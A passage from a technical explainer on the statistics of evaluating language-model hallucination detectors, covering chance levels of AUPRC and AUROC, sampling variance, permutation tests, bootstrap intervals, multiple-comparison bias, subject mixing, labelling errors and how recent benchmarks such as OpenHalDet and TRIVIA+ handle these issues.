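Average precision has a chance value slightly above π, because it measures precision only at the hallucinations' positions in the ranking, where the latest flag is always correct. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact value. For a complete ranking of n outputs, m of them hallucinations, it is:

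(1/n) × [n × (m − 1)/(n − 1) + Hₙ × (n − m)/(n − 1)]

Here Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. With 100 hallucinations among 10,000 outputs, the chance value is 1.09%, slightly above the prevalence of 1%. With five among 1,000, it is 1.15%, more than twice the prevalence of 0.5%. For the earlier list of nine outputs, four of them hallucinations, the chance value is 57% and the prevalence is 44%, so that list's average precision of 75% is 18 percentage points above chance rather than 31.

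### When most outputs are hallucinations

A high AUPRC can be below chance if hallucinations are common. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* tested nine detectors on five models that answer questions about images. Each model answered 4,392 questions, 12 about each of 366 images of the digestive tract. An automatic grader compared the models' answers with expert-verified ones, and any clinical error counted as a hallucination.

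The table shows three of the results. RadFlag measures whether ten sampled answers support the original one, and MaxEnt is the highest entropy at any token of the answer.

| Detector | Model | Chance AUPRC | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 73.05% | 37.03% |
| MaxEnt | MedGemma-4B | 76.5% | 86.02% | 59.46% |
| MaxEnt | Lingshu-32B | 44.1% | 62.02% | 74.70% |

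Random scores would have given an AUPRC of 76.5%, so 73% is below chance even though it looks strong. Comparing the two MaxEnt rows by AUPRC alone would also be misleading. MaxEnt ranks Lingshu-32B's answers better than MedGemma-4B's, but its AUPRC is much higher on MedGemma-4B because that model hallucinates far more often.

### What an AUROC below 0.5 means

RadFlag's AUROC of 37.03% means that MedGemma-4B's good answers scored higher than its hallucinations in about 63% of pairs, counting ties as half, so reversing the score would give an AUROC of about 63%. An AUROC well below 50% shows that the score is informative but tends to rank answers in the wrong order.

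The cause can be a sign error in the code or the behaviour of the model. Detectors based on repeated sampling are built on the assumption that a model's answers contradict each other when it hallucinates. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* reports that Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples for an image of the cecum, the first part of the large intestine. SelfCheckGPT-NLI, which looks for contradictions between samples, gave this wrong answer a score of only 0.105 out of 1. The detector's AUROC was 42.8% on Lingshu-32B and 76.3% on another model, LLaVA-Med-7B.

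About 20% of Lingshu-32B's hallucinations had at least 80% agreement between samples. AUROC falls below 0.5 only if the model's correct answers tend to vary more between samples than its wrong ones. The 20% share alone can't explain such a result, because a detector could still rank the other 80% of hallucinations correctly.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) shows how to tell a real reversal from a programming mistake. The detector it examines adds noise to an image and measures how similar the image remains, on the assumption that AI-generated images change more than real ones. At one noise level, images from two of seven generators changed less than real ones, so the AUROCs for those two generators were below 0.5. A sign error would have reversed the results for all seven. The reversal also disappeared at a lower noise level, and two independent scoring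 runs agreed closely.

The direction may also depend on the kind of mistake. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports AUROCs far below 0.5 for one type of hallucination, while one of its scores detected incoherent answers almost perfectly.

### Why checking the direction requires labels

Unlabelled scores don't show which end of the distribution contains the hallucinations. Reversing the scores only mirrors the histogram. Even a small separate group at one end could consist of unusual but correct answers.

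Researchers who correct a reversed score have used labels to do so. *HalluScan* found that, for small models, three of its six methods scored correct answers slightly higher than hallucinations, and it reversed all three before reporting results. One of them, semantic entropy, was apparently backwards because small models kept repeating the same common misconceptions. The other two gave nearly the same score to every answer, so reversing them may have mostly fit noise.

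*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reversed a score for one family of models but not another, which raised the AUROC on the combined data from 0.556 to 0.669. Within each family, the AUROC was only 0.524 or 0.509. Most of the combined score's advantage over chance must therefore come from comparing answers across families, where knowing which model wrote an answer can help if one family hallucinates more. The corrected score would help little when applied to a single model.

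A small labelled sample is enough to check the direction of a strong detector. With five hallucinations and 100 good outputs, an AUROC near the invented detector's 0.856 would be about 2.7 standard deviations above chance. A detector with an AUROC of 0.6 needs about 33 hallucinations to reach two standard deviations, and finding that many at a prevalence of 1% means checking about 3,300 random outputs.

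### How much the AUROC varies by chance

The AUROC is an average over all P hallucinations. For each hallucination, it takes the share of good outputs that score lower than it. If the scores carry no information, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12. With an unlimited number of good outputs, the variance of the AUROC is 1/(12P).

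A limited number N of good outputs adds two more terms:

variance = 1/(12P) + 1/(12N) + 1/(12PN)

Taking the square root and combining the terms gives the standard deviation:

√((P + N + 1) / (12 × P × N))

*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) gives this formula and a correction for ties. Ties reduce the standard deviation, but usually not by much. If half of all outputs shared one score and the rest all had different scores, it would be about 6% smaller.

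| Hallucinations | Good outputs | Standard deviation | Range for 95% of useless detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0.133 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 5 | 995 | 0.129 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 99,995 | 0.129 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 20 | 1,141 | 0.065 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

In the first three rows, which all have five hallucinations, increasing the good outputs from 95 to 99,995 lowers the standard deviation by only 3%. With more good outputs, each hallucination's position in the ranking is more precise, but there are still only five positions to average. Adding 15 hallucinations to the first row would nearly halve its standard deviation. The last row has a tenth as many outputs as the row above it but a smaller standard deviation, because it contains more hallucinations. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems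 based on logistic regression* reports that the literature suggests 100 events, equivalent to 100 hallucinations here, for testing a medical score on new patients.

Bad luck does not explain RadFlag's AUROC of 0.37 on MedGemma-4B. With about 3,360 hallucinations and 1,032 good answers, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.010, so the result is more than 12 standard deviations below chance. The formula assumes independent answers, but the answers to the 12 questions about each image are not independent. Even if each set of 12 carried only as much information as one answer, the result would still be 3.6 standard deviations below chance.

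Recall at a low FPR is even less reliable with five hallucinations, because it can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. At an FPR of 1%, a useless detector has about a 5% chance of catching at least one of the five, which would give it a measured recall of at least 20%. The invented detector's true recall is also 20%. Average precision can jump in the same way, since it is at least 20% whenever the highest-scoring output is a hallucination.

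### The random predictions of Hermary and colleagues

In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary and colleagues generated random predictions 100 times for each class ratio from 99:1 to 1:99. The average AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every ratio, but runs above the average exceeded it by up to about 0.25 on average. They conclude that one lucky run could give a useless detector an AUROC of about 0.75, and that F1 and the Matthews correlation are less prone to this.

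The paper doesn't state how many examples each run contained, and the result depends on that number. With 100 examples at a ratio of 1:99, there is only one positive, so a useless detector's AUROC is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The values above 0.5 exceed it by an average of 0.25, which is the reported figure. Larger tests with the same ratio give much smaller deviations.

| Examples at a ratio of 1:99 | Positives | Average upward deviation |
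|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.02 |

The experiment therefore probably used about 100 examples per run, and the instability came from having only one positive example. The result does not show that AUROC is unstable in large tests where hallucinations are rare.

Comparison with the other two measures, the Matthews correlation and F1, also needs care. Hermary and colleagues rescaled the Matthews correlation to run from 0 to 1, which moves its chance level to 0.5 and halves its deviations. When positives are rare, F1 has a chance level close to zero, so a deviation of 0.05 can be larger than the chance level. When positives were very common, Hermary and colleagues' random predictions had an F1 of about 0.70, as expected if they flagged about half of the examples. Flagging every example would have given an F1 of 0.995 with 99 positives for each negative.

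### Permutation tests

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a result as good as the observed one. It keeps the scores fixed, shuffles the labels among the outputs, and recalculates the AUROC. After many shuffles, the p-value is:

(1 + shuffles with an AUROC at least as high) / (1 + total shuffles)

With only nine outputs in the list, we can check every arrangement. There are 126 ways to place four hallucinations among nine positions, and 18 of them give an AUROC of 0.75 or more. The p-value is 18/126, or about 14%, so an AUROC of 0.75 on this list is weak evidence that the detector works.

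For larger test sets, the standard deviation formula and a normal distribution usually give nearly the same answer as shuffling. In Chaibub Neto's simulations, the normal approximation was poor with 15 test examples but reasonable with 30 or 100. Shuffling is still useful for measures with no simple formula, such as F1 at a chosen threshold.

The spread of the shuffled results matters more than their average. *PARALLAX* (2026), which checks whether hallucination detectors exploit flaws in benchmarks, shuffled the labels 30 times for each AUROC above 0.85 and reported the average shuffled AUROC. This average should be near 0.5 even when the test contains few hallucinations, so it can reveal a faulty calculation but not how easily chance could produce a high AUROC. With only 30 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 3.2%.

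If a benchmark mixes several subjects, a detector may score well just by recognising the subject with the most errors. A restricted permutation shuffles labels only within each subject, so the shuffled results keep that advantage. Chaibub Neto simulated a classifier that could detect a characteristic associated with a disease but not the disease itself. Its AUROC was about 0.75, but a restricted permutation gave a p-value of 0.59.

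A permutation test assumes that a useless detector gives hallucinations and good outputs the same score distribution. But a detector can also have an AUROC of 0.5 when the two distributions differ. Suppose the scores of good outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of hallucinations have the same mean but a standard deviation of 3. The AUROC is 0.5, yet at an FPR of 1% the detector catches 22% of hallucinations, slightly more than the invented detector does.

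In that case the usual formula also understates the random variation. With five hallucinations and many good outputs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.13, but the actual value would be 0.19 because most hallucinations would score near the top or the bottom. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) derives a test of whether the AUROC is 0.5 without assuming that the two distributions are the same.

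### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval gives a range of AUROCs compatible with the data. A common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which draws outputs from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, computes the AUROC on each new set, and reports the range of the middle 95%.

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, used this method to compare four detectors on two small language models. Each model answered 200 trivia questions, but Llama-3.2-3B got only 12 right and Qwen2.5-3B only five. Correct answers were the rare class, which limited the precision of the AUROC estimates just as rare hallucinations would. The intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. Semantic entropy on Llama, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.691 with an interval from 0.499 to 0.859.

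Semantic entropy ranked last of the four detectors on Llama and first on Qwen. The rank correlation between the two models was −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". But random orderings would produce a correlation that low one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orderings of four detectors give −0.80 or lower. On Qwen, all four AUROCs were between 0.856 and 0.892. Moving one of the five correct answers from one end of a detector's ranking of the answers to the middle would change its AUROC by 0.1.

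They also call a simple word-overlap detector statistically indistinguishable from the sampling-based ones because the intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, especially when all the detectors score the same answers. A paired permutation test is more sensitive because it randomly swaps the two detectors' results for each answer and recalculates the difference between their AUROCs. The endoscopy benchmark used a paired test with 2,000 permutations to compare its best detector, which was trained on labelled answers, with the strongest alternative for each model. The differences ranged from 9.5 to 33.5 percentage points, all with p-values below 0.001. The test probably overstated the evidence because it treated answers about the same image as independent, though the differences are large.

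The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when one class is very small. If all five hallucinations in a test score higher than every good output, every resampled set also has an AUROC of 1. The interval then has zero width, even though a sixth hallucination might have scored much lower.

### Choosing the best of many detectors

If a researcher tests several detectors and reports the best, its AUROC is likely to be above 0.5 even if none of them works. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With five hallucinations and 995 good outputs, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.129, so the best of 20 such detectors has an expected AUROC of 0.5 + 1.87 × 0.129, or about 0.74.

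| Useless detectors tried | 5 hallucinations, 995 good | 20 hallucinations, 1,141 good | 100 hallucinations, 9,900 good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Trying different model layers, sample counts or entropy formulas has the same effect as trying different detectors. So does choosing the direction of a score after seeing the labels. With five hallucinations, a useless score has an expected AUROC of 0.60 if its user always picks the better direction.

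Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, recommend comparing the best of several accuracy scores with the expected best score of the same number of random guessers. On a yes-or-no test with 100 questions, a single random guesser is expected to get 50% right, and the best of ten is expected to get 57.5%. They tested six language models on 16 tasks and kept the best of up to 200 prompts each time. Of the 255 results that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 did not beat the stricter one.

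The same problem arises when researchers test many combinations of detector and model for significance. In a second experiment, with questions about common misconceptions, Mittal and Mittal tested eight combinations, and only one had a 95% interval that excluded 0.5. If all eight were useless and the tests were independent, at least one interval would still exclude 0.5 about a third of the time, so Mittal and Mittal do not treat the one they found as evidence that the detector worked.

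The figures in the table assume independent detectors. Real detectors often share a signal, such as disagreement between the same sampled answers, so their best result strays less from the chance level. A permutation test can account for this by scoring all the detectors against the same shuffled labels, recording the highest AUROC, and repeating with new shuffles. The best AUROC on the real labels then has to beat the recorded values.

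Testing the chosen detector on new labelled outputs brings its chance level back to 0.5. When hallucinations are rare, few are left for this test. A team with ten labelled hallucinations could use five to choose a detector and five to test it, but a useless detector's AUROC would then have a standard deviation of 0.13 in the final test, compared with 0.09 if the team had used all ten.

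## What besides the detector can move the AUROC?

Adding more non-hallucinated outputs like those already in the test set doesn't change the AUROC on average. But mixing subjects, mislabelling outputs or leaving out certain kinds of output can change it a lot, even with the same detector.

### Mixing subjects with different hallucination rates

*HalluScan* tested six detectors on answers from four small language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three sets, giving 200 answers per set. The hallucination rate was 2.5% on commonsense questions (multiple-choice school science), 74% on open-domain questions (real Google searches) and 93% on scientific questions (a benchmark of common misconceptions).

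Suppose a test set contains only the commonsense and scientific answers, and a useless detector scores every scientific answer 1 and every commonsense answer 0.

| | Hallucinations | Good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific (score 1) | 186 | 14 |
| Commonsense (score 0) | 5 | 195 |

There are 191 × 209 = 39,919 ways to pair a hallucination with a good answer. The detector ranks 186 × 195 = 36,270 pairs correctly and 5 × 14 = 70 wrongly. The other 3,579 pairs are ties, because both answers are on the same subject. The AUROC is therefore:

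(36,270 + ½ × 3,579) / 39,919 = 0.95

Within each subject the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are the same. In general, if w is the share of pairs in which both answers are on the same subject:

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC on same-subject pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on mixed pairs)

Here w is only 9%, so the pooled AUROC barely measures how well the detector separates good and bad answers to similar questions. With all three of *HalluScan*'s question sets, w is 13%, and a score that depends only on the subject has an AUROC of 0.91. The best of the six real detectors had a pooled AUROC of 0.688.

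That detector was self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in each of its own claims. Self-consistency, which measures agreement between five sampled answers, came second with 0.638. But self-consistency did better on two of the three subjects, scoring 0.64 against 0.555 on open-domain questions and 0.932 against 0.715 on commonsense. It did worse on scientific questions, scoring 0.677 against 0.710. Self-evaluation ranks first in the pooled results because it does better on mixed pairs.

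Pooling can also make a detector look worse or better than it is. A detector that looks up evidence for each claim had a pooled AUROC of 0.454, worse than chance, but about 0.61 on open-domain questions and 0.62 on scientific ones. Another, which uses a separate model to check whether evidence supports each claim, had a pooled AUROC of 0.584. Its AUROCs of 0.62 on scientific questions and 0.41 on open-domain ones imply an average of at most about 0.51 on same-subject pairs, so nearly all of its advantage over chance came from pairs that mixed subjects.

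Mixing language models has the same effect as mixing subjects. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.932 on commonsense questions, but all five hallucinations there came from one model, SmolLM2. Among SmolLM2's own 50 answers, the AUROC was only 0.778. The two figures imply that the five hallucinations scored higher than other models' good answers in about 98% of pairs. Much of the 0.932 therefore reflects a difference between SmolLM2 and the other models, not between SmolLM2's right and wrong answers.

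### A rule that reads only the task

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the leading results published for ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against source documents. ReDeEP is a detector that uses a model's attention and internal activations to estimate whether an answer relied on the supplied text or on the model's memory.

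RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions, summarising news and describing a business from structured data. For Llama-2-7B, 82% of the business descriptions in the test set were hallucinations, compared with about 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that labels every business description as a hallucination and everything else as good.

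| Test answers | ReDeEP's AUROC | Naive classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Question answering | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| All three together | 0.73 | 0.71 |

ReDeEP's pooled AUROC is higher than its AUROC on any single task. The figures imply that it correctly ranked about 55% of pairs from the same task and 80% of pairs from different tasks. The naive classifier also matched or beat two supervised detectors that had pooled AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.71.

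A detector based on internal activations can easily identify which task a prompt belongs to. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in a distinctive format, and a simple classifier trained on the model's last-layer activations recognised them perfectly. This doesn't prove that ReDeEP uses the same information, but when the tasks are scored separately, there is little other evidence that it can detect hallucinations.

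Knowing which task produces more hallucinations helps someone who reviews a mixture of tasks, but they don't need a detector for that because they already know which task each output came from. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with a naive classifier that uses only the task, and reporting results for each task separately.

They also recommend tuning even an unsupervised detector on one dataset and testing it on another, because its settings can still depend on the data. ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly itself, but 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

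### One threshold for several subjects

If scores run higher in one subject, a single percentile threshold for all outputs flags mostly outputs from that subject. Suppose the invented detector scores 5,000 outputs in each of two subjects, both with a hallucination rate of 1%, and every score in the second subject is 2 points higher. The top 5% of all outputs then contains 496 outputs from the second subject and four from the first. These include 29 of the 50 hallucinations in the second subject but only about two of the 50 in the first. Flagging the top 5% of each subject separately also gives 500 flags but catches 43 hallucinations instead of 30.

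Equal percentages are not always best. Suppose instead that good outputs have the same score distribution in both subjects, and so do hallucinations, but the hallucination rates are 0.2% and 1.8%. The user finds the most hallucinations with 500 flags by setting the two cut-offs so that an output at either one is equally likely to be a hallucination, which puts 487 of the flags in the second subject.

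| Rule for 500 flags | Found when scores differ by 2 points | Found when hallucination rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for all outputs | 30 of 100 | 43 of 100 |
| Top 5% of each subject | 43 | 42 |
| Best pair of cut-offs | 43 | 51 |

Having nearly all the flags in one subject is therefore a mistake in the first case and the best choice in the second. Unlabelled scores don't show which case applies, so someone has to check a sample from each subject.

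*HalluScan* tested how well thresholds transfer between subjects by choosing the threshold with the highest F1 on one subject and using it on another. Thresholds from the open-domain and scientific questions gave an average F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on those two subjects but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. These thresholds were at best barely better than flagging every answer, which gives an F1 of 0.85 on open-domain questions, 0.96 on scientific ones and 0.05 on commonsense ones.

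*HalluScan* recommends a separate threshold for each subject, but this takes more data. Suppose a user has 10,000 unlabelled outputs spread evenly over ten subjects. A single 5% cut-off has 500 outputs above it and a relative error of about 4%. Separate cut-offs have 50 outputs above each and an error of about 14%. Reducing that error to 4% in every subject takes 100,000 outputs. If the thresholds are instead set from a percentile of good outputs, for an FPR of 1%, the workable minimum rises from about 2,500 good outputs to 25,000. *HalluScan*'s scientific questions produced only 14 good answers, so the lowest FPR that the rank method could guarantee for them is 1/15, or 6.7%.

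A compromise is to subtract each subject's mean score, divide by that subject's standard deviation, and take one percentile of all the adjusted scores. With 1,000 normally distributed scores per subject, this reduces the relative error of a 1% flag rate from about 32% to about 20%. It works only if the subjects' score distributions have the same shape, and it removes any real difference in average risk between subjects along with differences in scale.

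### When good outputs carry the wrong label

Suppose a person or program labels the 10,000 outputs in the invented example and marks all 100 hallucinations correctly, but also marks 2% of the 9,900 good outputs as hallucinations. The test set then has 298 labelled hallucinations, 198 of them good outputs. A perfect detector scores the 100 real hallucinations above everything else, but scores the other 198 like any other good outputs. Its measured AUROC is (100 × 1 + 198 × 0.5) / 298, or 0.67.

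Let a be the share of labelled hallucinations that are really good, and b the share of outputs labelled good that are really hallucinations. Then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Suppose one output is labelled a hallucination and another is labelled good. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a) × (1 − b), and the detector's ranking then matches the labels with probability equal to its true AUROC. Both labels are wrong with probability a × b, and the chance of a match is then 1 minus the true AUROC. Otherwise, both outputs belong to the same class, so the ranking matches the labels half the time. Weighting these cases by their probabilities and adding them gives the formula. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses an equivalent version for the share of wrongly ranked pairs.

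The formula assumes the labelling errors are unrelated to the detector's score. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) makes a similar assumption, that the real members of each class have the same distribution whichever label they received. For the formula to hold in the example, the 198 good outputs that were wrongly marked must have the same score distribution as the other good outputs.

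The shares a and b are the proportions of wrong labels within each labelled group, which is how *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines contamination. They differ from the labeller's own error rates. In the example, the labeller's FPR is 2%, but a is 66%. Even with the same labeller, the damage to the AUROC depends on prevalence.

| Prevalence | Labelled hallucinations that are really good | Measured AUROC of a perfect detector | Measured AUROC of the invented detector |
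|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 66% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Class imbalance therefore doesn't affect the AUROC when the labels are right, but it greatly magnifies the effect of wrong labels. The direction of the errors also matters. A labeller who missed 20 of the 100 hallucinations but never labelled a good output a hallucination would lower a perfect detector's AUROC only to 0.999, because those 20 are a small fraction of the 9,920 outputs labelled good.

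Errors of this kind shrink every detector's advantage over 0.5 by the same factor, so they don't favour any detector on average, but they make detectors harder to tell apart. In the example, true AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.75 would become 0.62 and 0.58. A user who knows a and b can reverse the formula, but dividing by 1 − a − b, which is 0.34 here, triples the sampling error. Having someone recheck the labelled hallucinations is more reliable. They would need to read only 298 of the 10,000 outputs to remove all 198 errors.

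### When labelling errors favour a detector

Labelling errors can raise the AUROC if they fall on outputs that the detector also scores highly. Suppose length is unrelated to hallucination, and the labeller in the example wrongly marks the 198 longest good outputs as hallucinations. A useless detector that measures only length would then have an AUROC of about 0.84, higher than the 0.67 of a perfect detector whose scores don't depend on length.

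Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) report a real case of this problem in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. A detector that uses the probability of a whole answer, without adjusting for length, tends to give long answers high scores. Automatic labels often come from ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The common F1 version of ROUGE penalises extra words, so it tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct.

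One study compared eight detectors on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the labelling method. The detectors' ranking changed with the labels. Answer length alone was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or from the similarity of embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but it ranked last when a language model judged the answers. On 450 answers that four people had also labelled, the language-model labels matched the human labels best.

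Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much ROUGE labels can change published results. They labelled answers from two models on three question sets, first with ROUGE and then with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Switching from ROUGE to the judge lowered AUROC most for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with a language-model judge |
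|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy moved from fourth place to first. The AUROC of perplexity, which ranks answers the same way as average log-probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a drop of 45.9%, but they divide the difference by the lower figure, and dividing by the original figure gives 31%. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

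Some AUROCs rose when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE labels. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the AUROC of perplexity rose from 0.733 to 0.789 and that of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832. ROUGE labels can therefore lower a detector's AUROC as well as raise it, depending on the model and the kind of answer.

The format of the answers explains part of the difference. When Janiak and colleagues showed the models five examples of the expected answers, the two AUROCs for effective rank on Llama moved closer together, from 0.765 and 0.638 to 0.707 and 0.678. The examples probably made correct answers look more like the references, so ROUGE mislabeled fewer answers.

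Janiak and colleagues also report that the mean and standard deviation of answer length can match or beat semantic entropy. Length may carry some information, since a model that doesn't know an answer may write more, but Santilli and colleagues' results suggest that much of its apparent predictive power comes from how answers are labeled. Comparing a detector with answer length takes little effort, and if the detector can't beat it, its AUROC is weak evidence that it detects hallucinations.

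Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers and found that about 40% of those ROUGE marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both figures are probably lower than they would be in a random sample.

Using a language model's labels can also raise the scores of detectors that resemble that model. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, tested this on TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers that people had checked against source documents. A language model's labels agreed with the human ones only 75% of the time. Chen and colleagues then scored the detectors against the human labels, the model's labels, and the human labels with 15% reversed at random. The table gives F1 because some of the detectors output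 only yes or no.

| Detector | Human labels | Language-model labels | 15% reversed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge with three examples | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement between samples) | 0.675 | 0.763 | 0.611 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

The first detector gained the most because it uses almost the same instructions as the labeller and so makes many of the same mistakes. It appears far better than the other two under the language model's labels, but all three are close under human labels.

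Human labels have errors too. After training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% when two agreed. If 11% of the labels in each class were wrong at TRIVIA+'s hallucination rate of 35%, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only about 0.88. The final labels are probably more accurate than that, since each sentence received two to six votes.

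### Test sets that leave out ordinary outputs

When hallucinations are rare, researchers often select outputs that are likely to contain them for the test set. This selection changes the AUROC if it changes the distribution of scores among the good outputs or among the hallucinations. Removing good outputs at random doesn't systematically change either distribution.

Suppose a researcher labels only the 5% of outputs that the invented detector scores highest, then tests the detector on them. This test set contains 43 hallucinations and 457 good outputs, all with scores above 1.68.

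| | All 10,000 outputs | Top 500 only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| FPR at a cut-off of 2.40 | 0.8% | 18% |
| TPR at a cut-off of 2.40 | 18% | 43% |

The easy good outputs are missing and the remaining ones are harder to separate from hallucinations, so the same cut-off has an FPR more than 20 times as high. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it adjusts for prevalence and assumes the FPR is right. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* took its translations largely from the extreme scores of several detectors, so FPRs measured on them have the same problem.

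Balanced test sets can cause a milder version of this effect if the good outputs are not a random sample. Suppose the researcher chooses good answers to questions as difficult as those that caused hallucinations, and this raises the good outputs' mean score by 0.5. The invented detector's AUROC then falls to 0.76, and its FPR rises as it did with the change of domain. Such a test set may be the right way to check whether the detector detects errors rather than difficult questions, but it gives the wrong FPR for ordinary use.

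Inserting errors on purpose usually makes a test too easy. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval, in which a language model wrote wrong answers on request, with RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, in which the errors arose naturally.

| Detector | AUROC on HaluEval | On RAGTruth | On TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
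| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.908 | 0.584 | 0.729 |

The datasets also differ in their questions, documents and language models, so inserted errors may not account for the whole gap. Still, an AUROC of 0.999 suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned to recognise answers written to be wrong. The good outputs can differ too. HalluPeer's fine-tuned detector had a higher FPR on real reviews than on the good reviews in the test with inserted errors.

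### How two recent benchmarks handle these problems

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, gives every detector the same answers and labels, so differences between detectors can't come from different test sets. It calculates an AUROC for each dataset and averages the results within each type of task, so no AUROC compares answers from different datasets. A single pooled figure would have hidden how widely the results vary by task. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 83% on choosing software tools, 76% on question answering and 64% on writing code.

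Mixing can still occur within a dataset. Li and colleagues report one figure for RAGTruth, and that figure could reflect differences between the dataset's tasks. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer by comparing it with reference answers. Li and colleagues describe these labels as consistent and scalable but not certified by people.

None of the AUROCs in OpenHalDet's main results table is below 50%, although many are only just above it. If some detectors were useless, about half of their results should fall below 50% by chance. Li and colleagues may therefore have used the labels to choose whether high or low values of some scores indicate hallucination, which would make weak detectors look slightly better than they are.

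TRIVIA+ instead uses natural errors and human labels. To save annotation work, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the largest of their three models gave an answer with very little word overlap with the reference. This raised the hallucination rate to 35%, but it also selected correct answers with unusual wording. They found that detectors' AUROCs differed by at most about 0.05 between answers with almost no overlap and those with slightly more. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison doesn't show how detectors perform on the answers the filter removed.

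TRIVIA+ also mixes sources with different hallucination rates, from 14% on questions about COVID-19 to 50% on DROP, whose questions require reasoning over a paragraph. A score based only on the source would have an AUROC of about 0.66. ReDeEP's AUROC on TRIVIA+ was 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model used to compute its scores. It did poorly partly because 14% to 22% of the test answers involved long documents that needed too much memory to process, and these answers all received a default score of 0.5.
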